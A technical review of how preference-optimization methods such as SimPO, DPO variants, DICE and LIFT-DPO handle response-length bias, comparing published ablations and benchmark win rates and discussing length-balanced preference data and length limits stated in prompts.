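Meng and colleagues tested how much averaging matters by removing it from SimPO. They trained Mistral-Base on existing UltraFeedback responses. For Mistral-Instruct, they sampled five answers per prompt from the model itself and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. Lengths are in characters for AlpacaEval 2 and tokens for Arena-Hard.

| Setup | Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2 length | Arena-Hard win rate | Arena-Hard length |
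|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 1,868 | 16.6% | 699 |
| | Without normalization | 11.9% | 13.2% | 2,345 | 9.4% | 851 |
| Mistral-Instruct | SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 2,193 | 21.0% | 539 |
| | Without normalization | 19.1% | 19.7% | 2,067 | 16.3% | 679 |

Without length normalization, the models produced long, repetitive text, and every win rate fell. Length does not fully explain the drop. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Instruct's answers were 6% shorter without normalization, but its length-controlled win rate fell by 13 points.

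The researchers also compared average log-probabilities across training pairs. With length normalization, the chosen response had the higher average regardless of the difference in length. Without it, the rejected response had the higher average in pairs where the chosen response was shorter. This is expected because such pairs receive little weight when the reward is a sum.

### A much smaller effect in later tests

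*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported a length-controlled win rate of 30.5% for SimPO without normalization on Mistral 7B Instruct, 11 points higher than in the original ablation. The figure is probably not a new measurement, because *AlphaDPO* had already published identical scores for DPO, SimPO and its own method without normalization.

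Comparing 30.5% with the 32.1% that Liao and colleagues list for ordinary SimPO would also be misleading, because the 32.1% matches the score in the original SimPO paper. AlphaDPO reports its own runs of both versions on four setups. "Newer labels" means that a stronger reward model chose the preferred answers.

| Starting model | Length-controlled, normalized | Length-controlled, not normalized | Raw, normalized | Raw, not normalized |
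|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 30.2% | 30.5% | 32.1% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 43.8% | 42.4% | 38.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, newer labels | 55.6% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.4% | 71.2% | 65.0% | 69.9% |

Un-normalized SimPO scored 19.1% in one study and 30.5% in the other, although both started from the same Mistral model and used the same preference pairs, so tuning is the more likely reason for the gap. SimPO's usual β of 2.0 to 2.5 is far too large for summed log-probabilities, since it would give almost no weight to pairs with a shorter chosen response. Meng and colleagues searched β between 0.01 and 0.1 for CPO, which also sums log-probabilities without a reference model. The gap would be unsurprising if their ablation kept SimPO's β while the later study chose a smaller one, but this is a conjecture because neither paper gives the β for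 its un-normalized run.

The testing conditions may also have differed. Ordinary DPO scored 26.8% on Mistral-Instruct in the SimPO paper and 20.3% in *AlphaDPO*.

How much normalization helps may still depend on the data. According to Meng and colleagues, chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones in the Mistral-Base data, while the two have similar lengths in the Mistral-Instruct data. *AlphaDPO* includes no test on Mistral-Base, so it does not contradict the result there.

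In the later study, normalization lowered SimPO's raw win rate in all four setups and raised its length-controlled rate in three. AlphaDPO's loss, which also averages log-probabilities, showed the same pattern, except that the length-controlled rate rose in all four. These results would be expected if normalization made answers shorter, although the paper reports no lengths. The changes in SimPO's length-controlled rate ranged from −0.3 to +6.4 points, far less than the 13 points in the original Mistral-Instruct ablation. Liao and colleagues' method, RMiPO, gained 4.4 points from normalization on Mistral 7B Instruct and 4.7 on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

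### Average log-probability and length

Meng and colleagues also measured the Spearman rank correlation between length and average log-probability on held-out responses. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. A value of 1 would mean that a longer response always had a higher average.

They interpret the 0.82 as a tendency to exploit length, and DPO's lower figure as evidence that the reference model partly counteracts it. But a positive correlation can exist without preference training, because later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict. The supervised model had about the same correlation as SimPO, and it is the relevant baseline. Compared with that baseline, DPO made long responses more likely relative to short ones, and SimPO hardly changed the correlation.

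The correlation is a poor predictor of how long a model's answers will be. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO's answers were about as short as SimPO's or slightly shorter, but some of the differences in their results were more than slight. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's answers averaged 1,477 characters against SimPO's 1,868 for Mistral-Base, 1,808 against 2,193 for Mistral-Instruct, and 1,585 against 1,795 for Llama-3-Base. DPO's answers were longer only for Llama-3-Instruct, at 1,883 against 1,825.

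The mismatch is possible because the correlation is measured across existing texts of different lengths. A model can give long responses a high average log-probability and still tend to end its own answers early.

Meng and colleagues cite SimPO's length-controlled win rate as stronger evidence against length exploitation, because they say it is consistently higher than the raw win rate. Their results contradict this for Mistral-Instruct, which has a length-controlled rate of 32.1% and a raw rate of 34.8%. The comparison is also weak evidence, because length control generally raises the win rate of a model whose answers are shorter than the GPT-4 Turbo baseline's, even if training made them much longer. Mistral-Base's answers grew from 914 to 1,868 characters with SimPO, and its length-controlled rate was still higher than its raw rate.

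### What the ablation shows about DPO

The ablation shows that summed log-probabilities can fail badly as a reward. It does not test DPO, because neither of the losses it compares uses a reference model. DPO sums log-ratios rather than log-probabilities, and its length-controlled win rates in the same experiments, 15.1% for Mistral-Base and 26.8% for Mistral-Instruct, were higher than those of un-normalized SimPO.

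Meng and colleagues ran a more direct test after the paper's first release by adding length normalization to DPO. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% for Mistral-Base but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% for Mistral-Instruct. They attribute the difference to the stronger length bias in the Mistral-Base data. If they are right, normalization would help DPO when the data is length-biased, but not in general. Poor tuning could also explain the drop, since the paper reports only one result per setup and doesn't state the β used for the normalized version.

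Normalized DPO came within half a point of SimPO on Mistral-Base, so in that setup most of SimPO's advantage over DPO seems to come from averaging log-probability, and very little from removing the reference model.

Adding a target margin to DPO did not help. The length-controlled rate was 15.2% for Mistral-Base and 23.0% for Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO already has a margin for each pair, because its loss can be rewritten with the term

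$$\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}=\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

in the place of γ. The chosen response's summed log-probability has to beat the rejected one's by more than the reference model's own difference.

### Training without a KL term

SimPO's objective has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. As with DPO, the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still produce degenerate text. A large γ increases this risk because it requires a wider gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities.

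The SimPO paper argues that, even without a reference model, three practical factors keep the model close to its starting point: a small learning rate, preference data that cover many domains and tasks, and language models' ability to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew. In its experiments, the KL divergence on held-out chosen responses stayed reasonably small, and a larger β reduced it further. The paper reports no collapse in well-tuned runs.

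Their later experiments support the point about the learning rate but also show its drawback. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with the newer labels.

| Learning rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The highest learning rate gave the best chat results but lowered the model's GSM8K score by 21 points. The released model used this rate. On Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, learning rates between 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ made little difference to any of the three scores. The safe range therefore depends on the starting model. Meng and colleagues did not test the effect of diverse data separately.

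Im and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct at the same learning rate, 10⁻⁷. In a sample of about 59,000 response tokens, the average log-ratio was −0.93 per token after SimPO and −0.30 after DPO. The typical token's probability therefore fell to about 39% of its original value with SimPO and 74% with DPO. For OLMo 7B, SimPO changed the probabilities less than DPO did, but its learning rate was only a third of DPO's. Without a reference model, SimPO relies heavily on the optimizer's settings to limit how much the model changes.

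Adding a supervised term, as RRHF and ORPO do, is another possible safeguard. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO in the setup with newer labels, the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, but the score on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt rose from 55.7% to 64.1%.

### Changes to the reward and the constraint

*SimPER* (2025) keeps the averaging but removes β, γ and the sigmoid. Its loss is

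$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}}=-\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Here π̄ is the length-normalized probability from N-DPO's penalty, also known as inverse perplexity. SimPO scales the gradients for both responses by one shared weight, while SimPER gives each response its own weight, equal to π̄. For average log-probabilities of −0.9 and −1.0, the weights are 0.41 and 0.37. If the rejected response's average falls to −4, its weight drops to 0.02, so training largely stops lowering its probability. This limits the damage from the missing KL term, but training also does little to raise the probability of a chosen response that has become very unlikely. Liao and colleagues found SimPER's training relatively unstable but give no measurements of this.

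N-SimPO, which Im and colleagues published in July 2026, restores a constraint by adding N-DPO's penalty to the SimPO loss. The table compares it with SimPO, and the last two columns give the change in average accuracy from the starting model, in points, on seven knowledge and reasoning tests.

| Starting model | Length-controlled, SimPO | Length-controlled, N-SimPO | Accuracy change, SimPO | Accuracy change, N-SimPO |
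|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.3% | 26.1% | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.7% | 25.5% | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 5.2% | 8.7% | −0.7 | −4.8 |

No model improved on both measures. Llama gained accuracy and lost a little in chat quality, while OLMo did the reverse. For both of these models, the selected learning rate was about three times as high with N-SimPO as with SimPO, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the changes.

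In *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) use a uniform reference model to obtain an upper bound on the DPO loss. They combine this bound with a loss designed to control length while widening the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. They report that the method controlled length, reduced the decline in response probabilities and outperformed existing methods on Mistral and Llama 3.

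### A different target margin for each pair

SimPO demands the same γ of every pair, however clear or doubtful the preference. AlphaDPO, also written α-DPO, replaces γ with

$$\gamma+\kappa M^{*}(x,y_w,y_l)$$

where M\* is DPO's reward margin for the pair, standardized over the dataset. (The paper calls the constant κ α, which here denotes the length penalty.) Training treats this target as fixed when it computes the gradient. Without that precaution, the length-controlled win rate on Llama 3 with the newer labels fell from 58.7% to 2.7%. AlphaDPO beat SimPO by 1.0 to 3.1 points in the four setups of its own study. It needs the reference model again, however, and M\* comes from summed log-ratios, so differences in length can affect the target even though the rewards are averages.

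RMiPO, from Liao and colleagues, sets a smaller target for clearly separated pairs, whereas AlphaDPO sets a larger one for pairs with a wide DPO margin. For each response, RMiPO computes how much the prompt raises the log-probability, log π_θ(y|x) − log π_θ(y), then subtracts the rejected response's value from the chosen one's. The target is 1.6 when this difference is zero or negative and decays exponentially towards 0.3 as it grows. The RMiPO and AlphaDPO papers both report gains over SimPO, so their results do not show which pairs should get the larger target.

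Liao and colleagues adapt only γ, arguing that β merely rescales the gradient. But β also appears inside the sigmoid, where it helps determine how large a gap the target requires. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are below.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| AlphaDPO | 21.0% | 32.3% | 24.6% | 46.6% |
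| SimPER | 22.4% | 37.8% | 25.2% | 48.5% |
| RMiPO | 22.3% | 38.1% | 25.2% | 49.1% |

The SimPO scores match those in the original paper, and the AlphaDPO scores for the Instruct models match those in *AlphaDPO*, so the table probably mixes results from separate studies. The adaptive target seems to account for only part of RMiPO's lead over SimPO. In RMiPO's ablation, the method still scored 37.2% on Mistral-Instruct and 47.2% on Llama-3-Instruct without the schedule for adjusting the target. The schedule added 0.9 points of the 6.0-point lead on Mistral-Instruct and 1.9 points of the 4.4-point lead on Llama-3-Instruct.

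## Balancing length in the preference pairs

SimPO and the other corrections so far change how the loss scores a preference pair. A developer can also keep the standard loss and change the pairs, so that length reveals less about which response won. There are four main ways to do this:

- drop pairs in which the two lengths differ by more than a set amount;
- drop pairs until the longer response wins about half the time;
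- choose the shortest of several responses with nearly equal scores;
- subtract a charge for length from the score that picks the chosen and the rejected response.

Dropping pairs works on any existing dataset. The other two options need several scored responses to each prompt, which iterative DPO produces anyway.

### Dropping pairs

A cap of 100 tokens on the length gap keeps a pair of 300 and 380 tokens and drops a pair of 300 and 450, whichever response won. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labellers' preference for length remains in the pairs that are kept. If their reward rises by 0.005 per token, a response that is 80 tokens longer wins 60% of otherwise equal comparisons, with or without the cap. As long as chains of small gaps connect short responses to long ones, the cap doesn't change the ideal model either. It can still help in practice, because training stops well before the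 ideal solution and the model learns less about length from pairs with small gaps.

The cap on the length gap has to apply whether the chosen or the rejected response is longer. If a developer drops only the pairs in which the chosen response is much longer, the shorter response is the chosen one in every remaining pair with a large gap, and the model learns to strongly prefer short responses.

Matching the share of wins between longer and shorter responses changes what the labels express, because whether a pair is kept depends on which response won. If the longer response wins a share p of the pairs, the developer keeps every pair that the shorter response won and a random fraction (1 − p)/p of the pairs that the longer response won. This lowers the log-odds that the longer response wins by log(p/(1 − p)). The method discards 20% of the data at p = 0.6 and 60% at p = 0.8.

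Even when longer and shorter responses win equally often, the chosen and rejected responses can still differ in average length. If the chosen response is 500 tokens longer in half the pairs and 50 tokens shorter in the other half, chosen responses are 225 tokens longer on average. A stricter version also balances the size of the gap, so that for each pair whose chosen response is about 200 tokens longer, there is another whose rejected response is about 200 tokens longer.

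### Choosing the shorter of near-equal responses

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) applies this rule in iterative DPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each one eleven times on a five-point scale. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest average scores, the rule is:

- the chosen response is the shortest one that scores at least S_max − τ(S_max − S_min);
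- the rejected response is the longest one that scores at most S_min + τ(S_max − S_min).

The tier width τ, which the paper writes as ρ, sets how large a score difference the rule ignores. If scores run from 3 to 5 and τ is 0.3, the chosen response is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected response is the longest one scoring at most 3.6. At τ = 0, the rule uses scores alone.

The researchers tested several settings in the fourth round of a simpler baseline, which does not train the model to judge. Response lengths on AlpacaEval 2 are in characters.

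| Setting | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 3 | 34.9% | 34.6% | 1,967 |
| Round 4, τ = 0 | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| Round 4, τ = 0.1 | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| Round 4, τ = 0.3 | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
| Round 4, cutoff at 2,500 characters | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

Widening the tier from τ = 0 to τ = 0.3 shortened answers by 12%. It raised the length-controlled win rate by about one point and lowered the raw win rate by four points. A plain cutoff on response length lowered both win rates, although its answers were about as long as those at τ = 0.1.

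The rule favours shorter answers instead of balancing the lengths, so the right τ depends on how strongly the judge favours longer ones. The full method, which also trains the model as a judge, needed a wider tier, meaning a larger τ. In the fourth round, its average answer length rose from 2,064 characters to 2,127 with τ = 0.3 but fell to 2,003 with τ = 0.4.

### DICE: a length charge on the labels

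Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, aimed for preference pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. Their method, DICE, takes a model that has already had one round of DPO and uses its implicit reward to label new pairs.

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score each answer by its implicit reward minus a length charge:

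   $$s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|$$

Here |y| is the answer's length in characters, and π_ref is the model from before the latest round of DPO. The method labels the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It repeats this labeling with different values of α and keeps the value that brings the average length gap closest to zero. It then runs ordinary DPO on these pairs, mixed with some of the original preference data.

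The search for α only re-ranks answers that already have scores, so it requires no training runs. R-DPO puts its α in the loss, so each new value requires another training run.

In the first round, without a length penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The direction of this gap is unsurprising, since the implicit reward of a model's own answers tends to rise with length. With a penalty of α = 0.023, the chosen responses were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones.

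At that value, an answer that is 1,000 characters longer needs an implicit reward 23 higher to get the same score. Suppose a 1,000-character answer has a reward of 30 and a 2,000-character answer has 45. The length penalty reduces their scores to 7 and −1, so the shorter answer ranks first even though its reward is lower. If the longer answer's reward were 60, its score would be 14 and it would rank first despite the penalty.

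The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for Zephyr 7B after one round of DICE. Before that round, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% and a raw win rate of 10.7%. The original pairs come from UltraFeedback.

| Original pairs in the mix | α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| | 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
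| | 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |
| Half | 0 | 15.9% | 19.1% | 2,600 |
| | 0.023 | 19.0% | 17.7% | 1,848 |
| | 0.046 | 14.9% | 10.8% | 1,185 |

When all the pairs were new, the length penalty shortened answers by 18% and raised both the raw and length-controlled win rates. The judge preferred the shorter answers even without an adjustment for length, so the penalty probably improved the labels as well as balancing the lengths. When half the pairs were original, answers became 29% shorter and the length-controlled win rate rose by three points, while the raw rate fell by about one. Doubling the penalty was harmful in both cases. The penalty that balanced the lengths worked best of the three values tested, but the experiment tried none in between, so it doesn't show that a length gap of exactly zero between chosen and rejected answers is ideal.

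Chen and colleagues also ran R-DPO on the pairs selected without a length penalty. With R-DPO's own penalty set to 0.05, its answers averaged 2,030 characters, close to DICE's 2,109, but its length-controlled win rate was only 16.0%, compared with 18.9% for DICE. With the penalty set to 0.02, the win rate was 16.3% and the answers averaged 2,629 characters, slightly longer than with no correction. R-DPO can only reweight pairs in which the chosen response is already much longer on average, whereas DICE picks different responses. The comparison covers only two penalty values, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

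The gains did not continue past the second round. Zephyr's length-controlled rate was 19.0%, 20.7% and 14.0% after successive rounds. A Llama 3 8B model that began at 18.2% reached 25.1% and 27.6%, then fell to 20.6%. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop.

Some sources of preference labels don't need a length penalty. When Chen and colleagues had the model score its own answers through a written prompt, the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers was smallest with no penalty (α = 0). *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses a very similar prompt but reports that its judge favours long answers. A developer therefore has to measure the gap for each combination of model and judge.

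### How length gaps arise in open datasets

Many open datasets pair responses from different models, and the choice of models can create a length gap between the responses before a judge compares them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposed a cheap way to build pairs without a judge, in which a larger model writes the chosen response and a smaller model writes the rejected one. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) measured the length gap for several such model combinations and for the OLMo 2 1B preference mix, which uses many generators and a judge.

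| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Chosen response longer | Median gap in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, ranked by a judge | Several models, ranked by a judge | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

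Dropping Gemma pairs until the longer response won only half the time would discard about 74% of them.

A short derivation, which is not in either paper, shows why such gaps matter so much to DPO. Let π_L be the larger generator and π_S the smaller one. Given two responses a and b, one from each generator, the probability that a came from the larger one is

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_L(a\mid x)}{\pi_S(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_L(b\mid x)}{\pi_S(b\mid x)}\right)$$

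This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log(π_L/π_S) as the reward. The ideal DPO model's probabilities are therefore proportional to π_ref · (π_L/π_S)^(1/β), which at β = 0.1 raises the ratio between the two generators' probabilities to the tenth power. If the larger model is 1.5 times as likely as the smaller one to write answers of a certain length, the trained model's odds of doing so rise by a factor of up to 58, whether or not that length makes answers better.

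Chosen responses can also be shorter than rejected ones. In the weak-model pairs of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they are generally shorter, possibly because the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the token limit. Curci and colleagues discarded truncated responses, which would remove most such cases. In the Skywork-Preference dataset, chosen responses average 2,057 tokens and rejected ones 2,337, according to *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. The Tülu 3 preference data are nearly balanced, at 443.9 and 441.3 tokens.

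### The length cap in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an explicit cap on the length difference within a pair. For most of the pairs used to train its Instruct models, either Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, or a GPT model judged answers from a pool of models. Before filtering, the chosen response was more than 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the Qwen pairs, and more than 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs.

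The developers limited the length gap to 100 tokens, but only for chat and multi-turn conversations. They wanted concise everyday answers and had found that extra length helped with reasoning tasks. If the chat pairs resembled the rest, the limit removed well over a fifth of them.

The developers trained models on datasets with different cutoffs and took the best checkpoint for each. They chose among these by weighing benchmark scores against length and reading the answers. The cutoff shortened answers substantially and lowered scores on length-sensitive tests such as the AIME and MATH math benchmarks, but in informal internal tests the developers almost always preferred the more concise model.

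After reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model instead performed better, and its training was more stable. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the developers suspect that shorter answers made better use of the limit of about 8,000 tokens per response. In their discussion, they give no scores for the capped and uncapped models, so the size of the trade-off is unclear. DPO with the cap still raised the smaller model's MATH score from 65.1% to 79.6% and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.8% to 43.3%.

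### Selection rules that ignore length

Other recipes filter pairs without any rule about length. Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix, a mixture of 190,000 pairs from five open datasets, by filtering on prompt quality, difficulty, type of task and reward. Models trained on UltraMix outperformed those trained on the larger Tülu 3 dataset on average across 14 benchmarks. The reward filter kept a pair only if a separate reward model also scored the chosen response higher, which held for about 70–80% of pairs in four of the five datasets. If that reward model favours long answers, the filter will tend to remove pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

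Selecting a subset of preference pairs can shift the length balance considerably. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examined three methods that estimate how useful each training example is. In the full pool of 155,000 human-labelled pairs, the chosen response was the shorter one 40.3% of the time. Among the 10% of pairs that each method ranked highest, the share was 45.3% for TRAK, 57.2% for influence functions and 80.6% for TracIn. In a random 10% of pairs, it was 39.9%. The researchers caution that these figures do not show whether the shift harmed the trained models, but the length balance needs to be checked again after any other filtering.

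### Balance overall and within groups of prompts

Curci and colleagues define balance as a condition on every feature that should not matter. Let f(y) be 1 if a response has some feature, such as more than 1,500 characters, and 0 otherwise. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when both responses have the same value, identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big|p_w-p_l\big|$$

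where p_w and p_l are the shares of chosen and rejected responses with the feature. If 70% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones exceed 1,500 characters, the accuracy is 70%. In a balanced dataset it is 50%. The paper derives the formula for independent responses, but it also holds when the prompt influences both lengths.

The same formula applies within any group of prompts, and opposite gaps in two groups can cancel. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half are casual chat. If the longer response wins 80% of the coding pairs and 20% of the chat pairs, it wins half overall. But coding prompts are distinguishable from chat prompts, so the model can still learn to write longer answers to coding prompts and shorter answers to chat prompts. A developer has to check the balance separately for each type of prompt to find such patterns.

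Balancing length also leaves other shortcuts in place. The OLMo 2 pairs have almost no length gap, yet models trained on them did worse than models trained on the judged mix. For mathematics problems from GSM8K, the researchers trained a classifier on formatting features such as bold text and heading marks, but not length. It scored 83% at telling chosen from rejected responses for one combination of generators and 100% for another, where chance is 50%.

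### What balancing discards and what it leaves

A rule based on length does not distinguish padding from useful detail, so it also discards or relabels pairs in which the longer answer was better. With the length penalty doubled and no original pairs in the training data, DICE's raw win rate fell below that of the starting model. In Olmo 3, mathematics scores fell even though the cap covered only chat and multi-turn pairs, so the model evidently learned to give shorter answers on other tasks too.

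DPO can lengthen answers even when the pairs are balanced. Chen and colleagues report that UltraFeedback's length gaps are almost evenly distributed, but in experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, DPO on that dataset lengthened most models' answers. One reason is that DPO can amplify a small length gap. At β = 0.1, an average gap of 5 tokens in the pairs could lengthen answers by about 50 tokens.

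Pairs with longer and shorter chosen responses can also influence training unequally even when there are equal numbers of each. DPO gives more weight to pairs with a larger loss, and Shao and colleagues found that these are mainly pairs with a longer chosen response.

DICE's results suggest that answers still grew somewhat longer. With balanced new pairs, Zephyr's answers averaged 2,109 characters, while another Mistral 7B model that Meng and colleagues trained with DPO on UltraFeedback averaged 1,477. The Llama model's raw win rate was 2.7 points below its length-controlled rate at the start and 3.4 points above it after two rounds, a change that usually means answers have become longer relative to the baseline's.

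## Training with length limits stated in the prompt

Length penalties, normalization and balanced pairs all push a model towards one typical length for each prompt. But a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) argue that the right length often depends on context that the prompt leaves out. They propose stating a limit in the prompt and training the model to obey it. The same long answer is then preferred under one limit and rejected under another, which gives the model a chance to learn to distinguish length from quality.

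### How a word limit changes a preference pair

Their method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), builds new pairs from an ordinary preference dataset. LIFT-DPO trains on the old and new pairs together with the standard DPO loss. LIFT skips pairs whose responses differ by fewer than ten words. It turns every other pair into two new ones by adding a sentence to the prompt that asks for an answer of at most a given number of words:

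- In one new pair, the limit is the length of the longer response plus ten words. Both responses meet it, so the original preference stands.
- In the other, the limit is a random number between the two lengths. Only the shorter response meets it, so the shorter response becomes the chosen one, whatever the labellers preferred.

Suppose one response has 220 words and the other has 140. The table shows which one wins.

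| Limit in the prompt | Labellers preferred the 220-word response | Labellers preferred the 140-word response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 words | 140 words |
| 230 words | 220 words | 140 words |
| 180 words | 140 words (flipped) | 140 words |

In the middle column, a model that ignores the limit cannot fit all three comparisons. In the last column, the limit makes no difference, so such pairs do not train the model to take it into account. The limit also overrides quality. If it is 180 words, a poor answer of 180 words ranks above an excellent one of 181.

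Yuan and colleagues started from 3,200 pairs of human-written answers from the OpenAssistant project. The chosen response was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and the other 223 pairs were too close in length to use. Each of the remaining 2,977 pairs produced two pairs with length limits, for a total of 5,954. The paper reports 1,083 flipped preferences, but its rule flips one for each of the 1,894 pairs with a longer chosen response.

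By that rule, the shorter response is preferred in 68% of the pairs with limits, compared with 36% of the original pairs. A model can therefore do fairly well by learning to write less whenever the prompt mentions a word limit, whatever the number is. At β = 0.1, the value used in the study, a model that learned only this would in theory multiply the odds of the shorter response over the longer one by about 2,000.

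### Benchmarks with length limits

Yuan and colleagues also built two tests, AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI. AlpacaEval-LI adds a word limit to 802 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, leaving out three that already had one. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and that answer is also the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise GPT-4 compares it with the baseline, given the original prompt without the limit. MT-Bench-LI does the same for 240 prompts, made by adding three limits to each of the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench.

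The leading models of early 2024 often exceeded the length limit. GPT-4 Turbo did so on 49% of AlpacaEval-LI prompts and Claude 3 Opus on 37%, compared with only 7% for the much weaker Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table gives the AlpacaEval-LI results for the trained models. Answers over the limit always lose, so the fifth column divides the win rate by the share of answers within the limit to give the win rate among those answers.

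| Starting model | Training | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate of answers within the limit | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base | DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 216 |
| | R-DPO, α = 0.1 | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% | 178 |
| | LIFT-DPO | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% | 151 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 12.2% | 135 |
| | LIFT-DPO | 2.7% | 14.2% | 14.6% | 140 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 202 |
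| | LIFT-DPO | 6.1% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 153 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 27.0% | 143 |
| | LIFT-DPO | 3.1% | 25.6% | 26.4% | 161 |

Models trained with LIFT-DPO exceeded the length limits much less often than those trained with DPO. On MT-Bench-LI, violation rates were 7–14% for LIFT-DPO and 21–61% for DPO. Most of LIFT-DPO's gain in win rate came from staying within the limits. Among answers within the limit, the two methods' win rates differ by at most 2.4 points, although the prompts behind those answers are not the same for both methods.

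LIFT-DPO taught models to follow length limits, not just to write briefly. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote longer answers after LIFT-DPO than after DPO, yet fewer of them exceeded the limit. Yuan and colleagues also lowered the AlpacaEval-LI limits in steps to a tenth of their original size. At that size, nearly all the limits were below 50 words, which was rare in the training data. The Llama 2 Base model trained with LIFT-DPO still exceeded fewer than 10% of them, while the DPO model exceeded almost all. R-DPO followed the same trend as DPO, because a length penalty makes answers shorter in general but does not let the user control their length.

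Changing the length limits given to one LIFT-DPO model moved its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 between 23% and 29%, which is further evidence that the benchmark's length control is imperfect. A later benchmark, *LIFEBench* (2025), tests how well models follow length instructions in English and Chinese, on tasks that include summarization, creative writing and reasoning.

### Response-conditioned comparisons

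Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, object that flipped preferences teach a model to favour worse content. Their alternative keeps the response fixed and compares two prompts for it. Each ordinary pair yields two new comparisons:

- For the chosen response y_w, they add a limit that the response breaks, giving a prompt x⁻. The response should fit the plain prompt x better than x⁻.
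- For the rejected response y_l, they add a limit that the response meets, giving a prompt x⁺. The response should fit x⁺ better than x.

If the chosen response has 220 words and the rejected one has 140, a limit of 180 words works for both. Both sides of each comparison contain the same text, so only the match between the response and the limit can explain the label, not the text's length or quality. The method also uses minimum lengths ("or more"), which LIFT does not.

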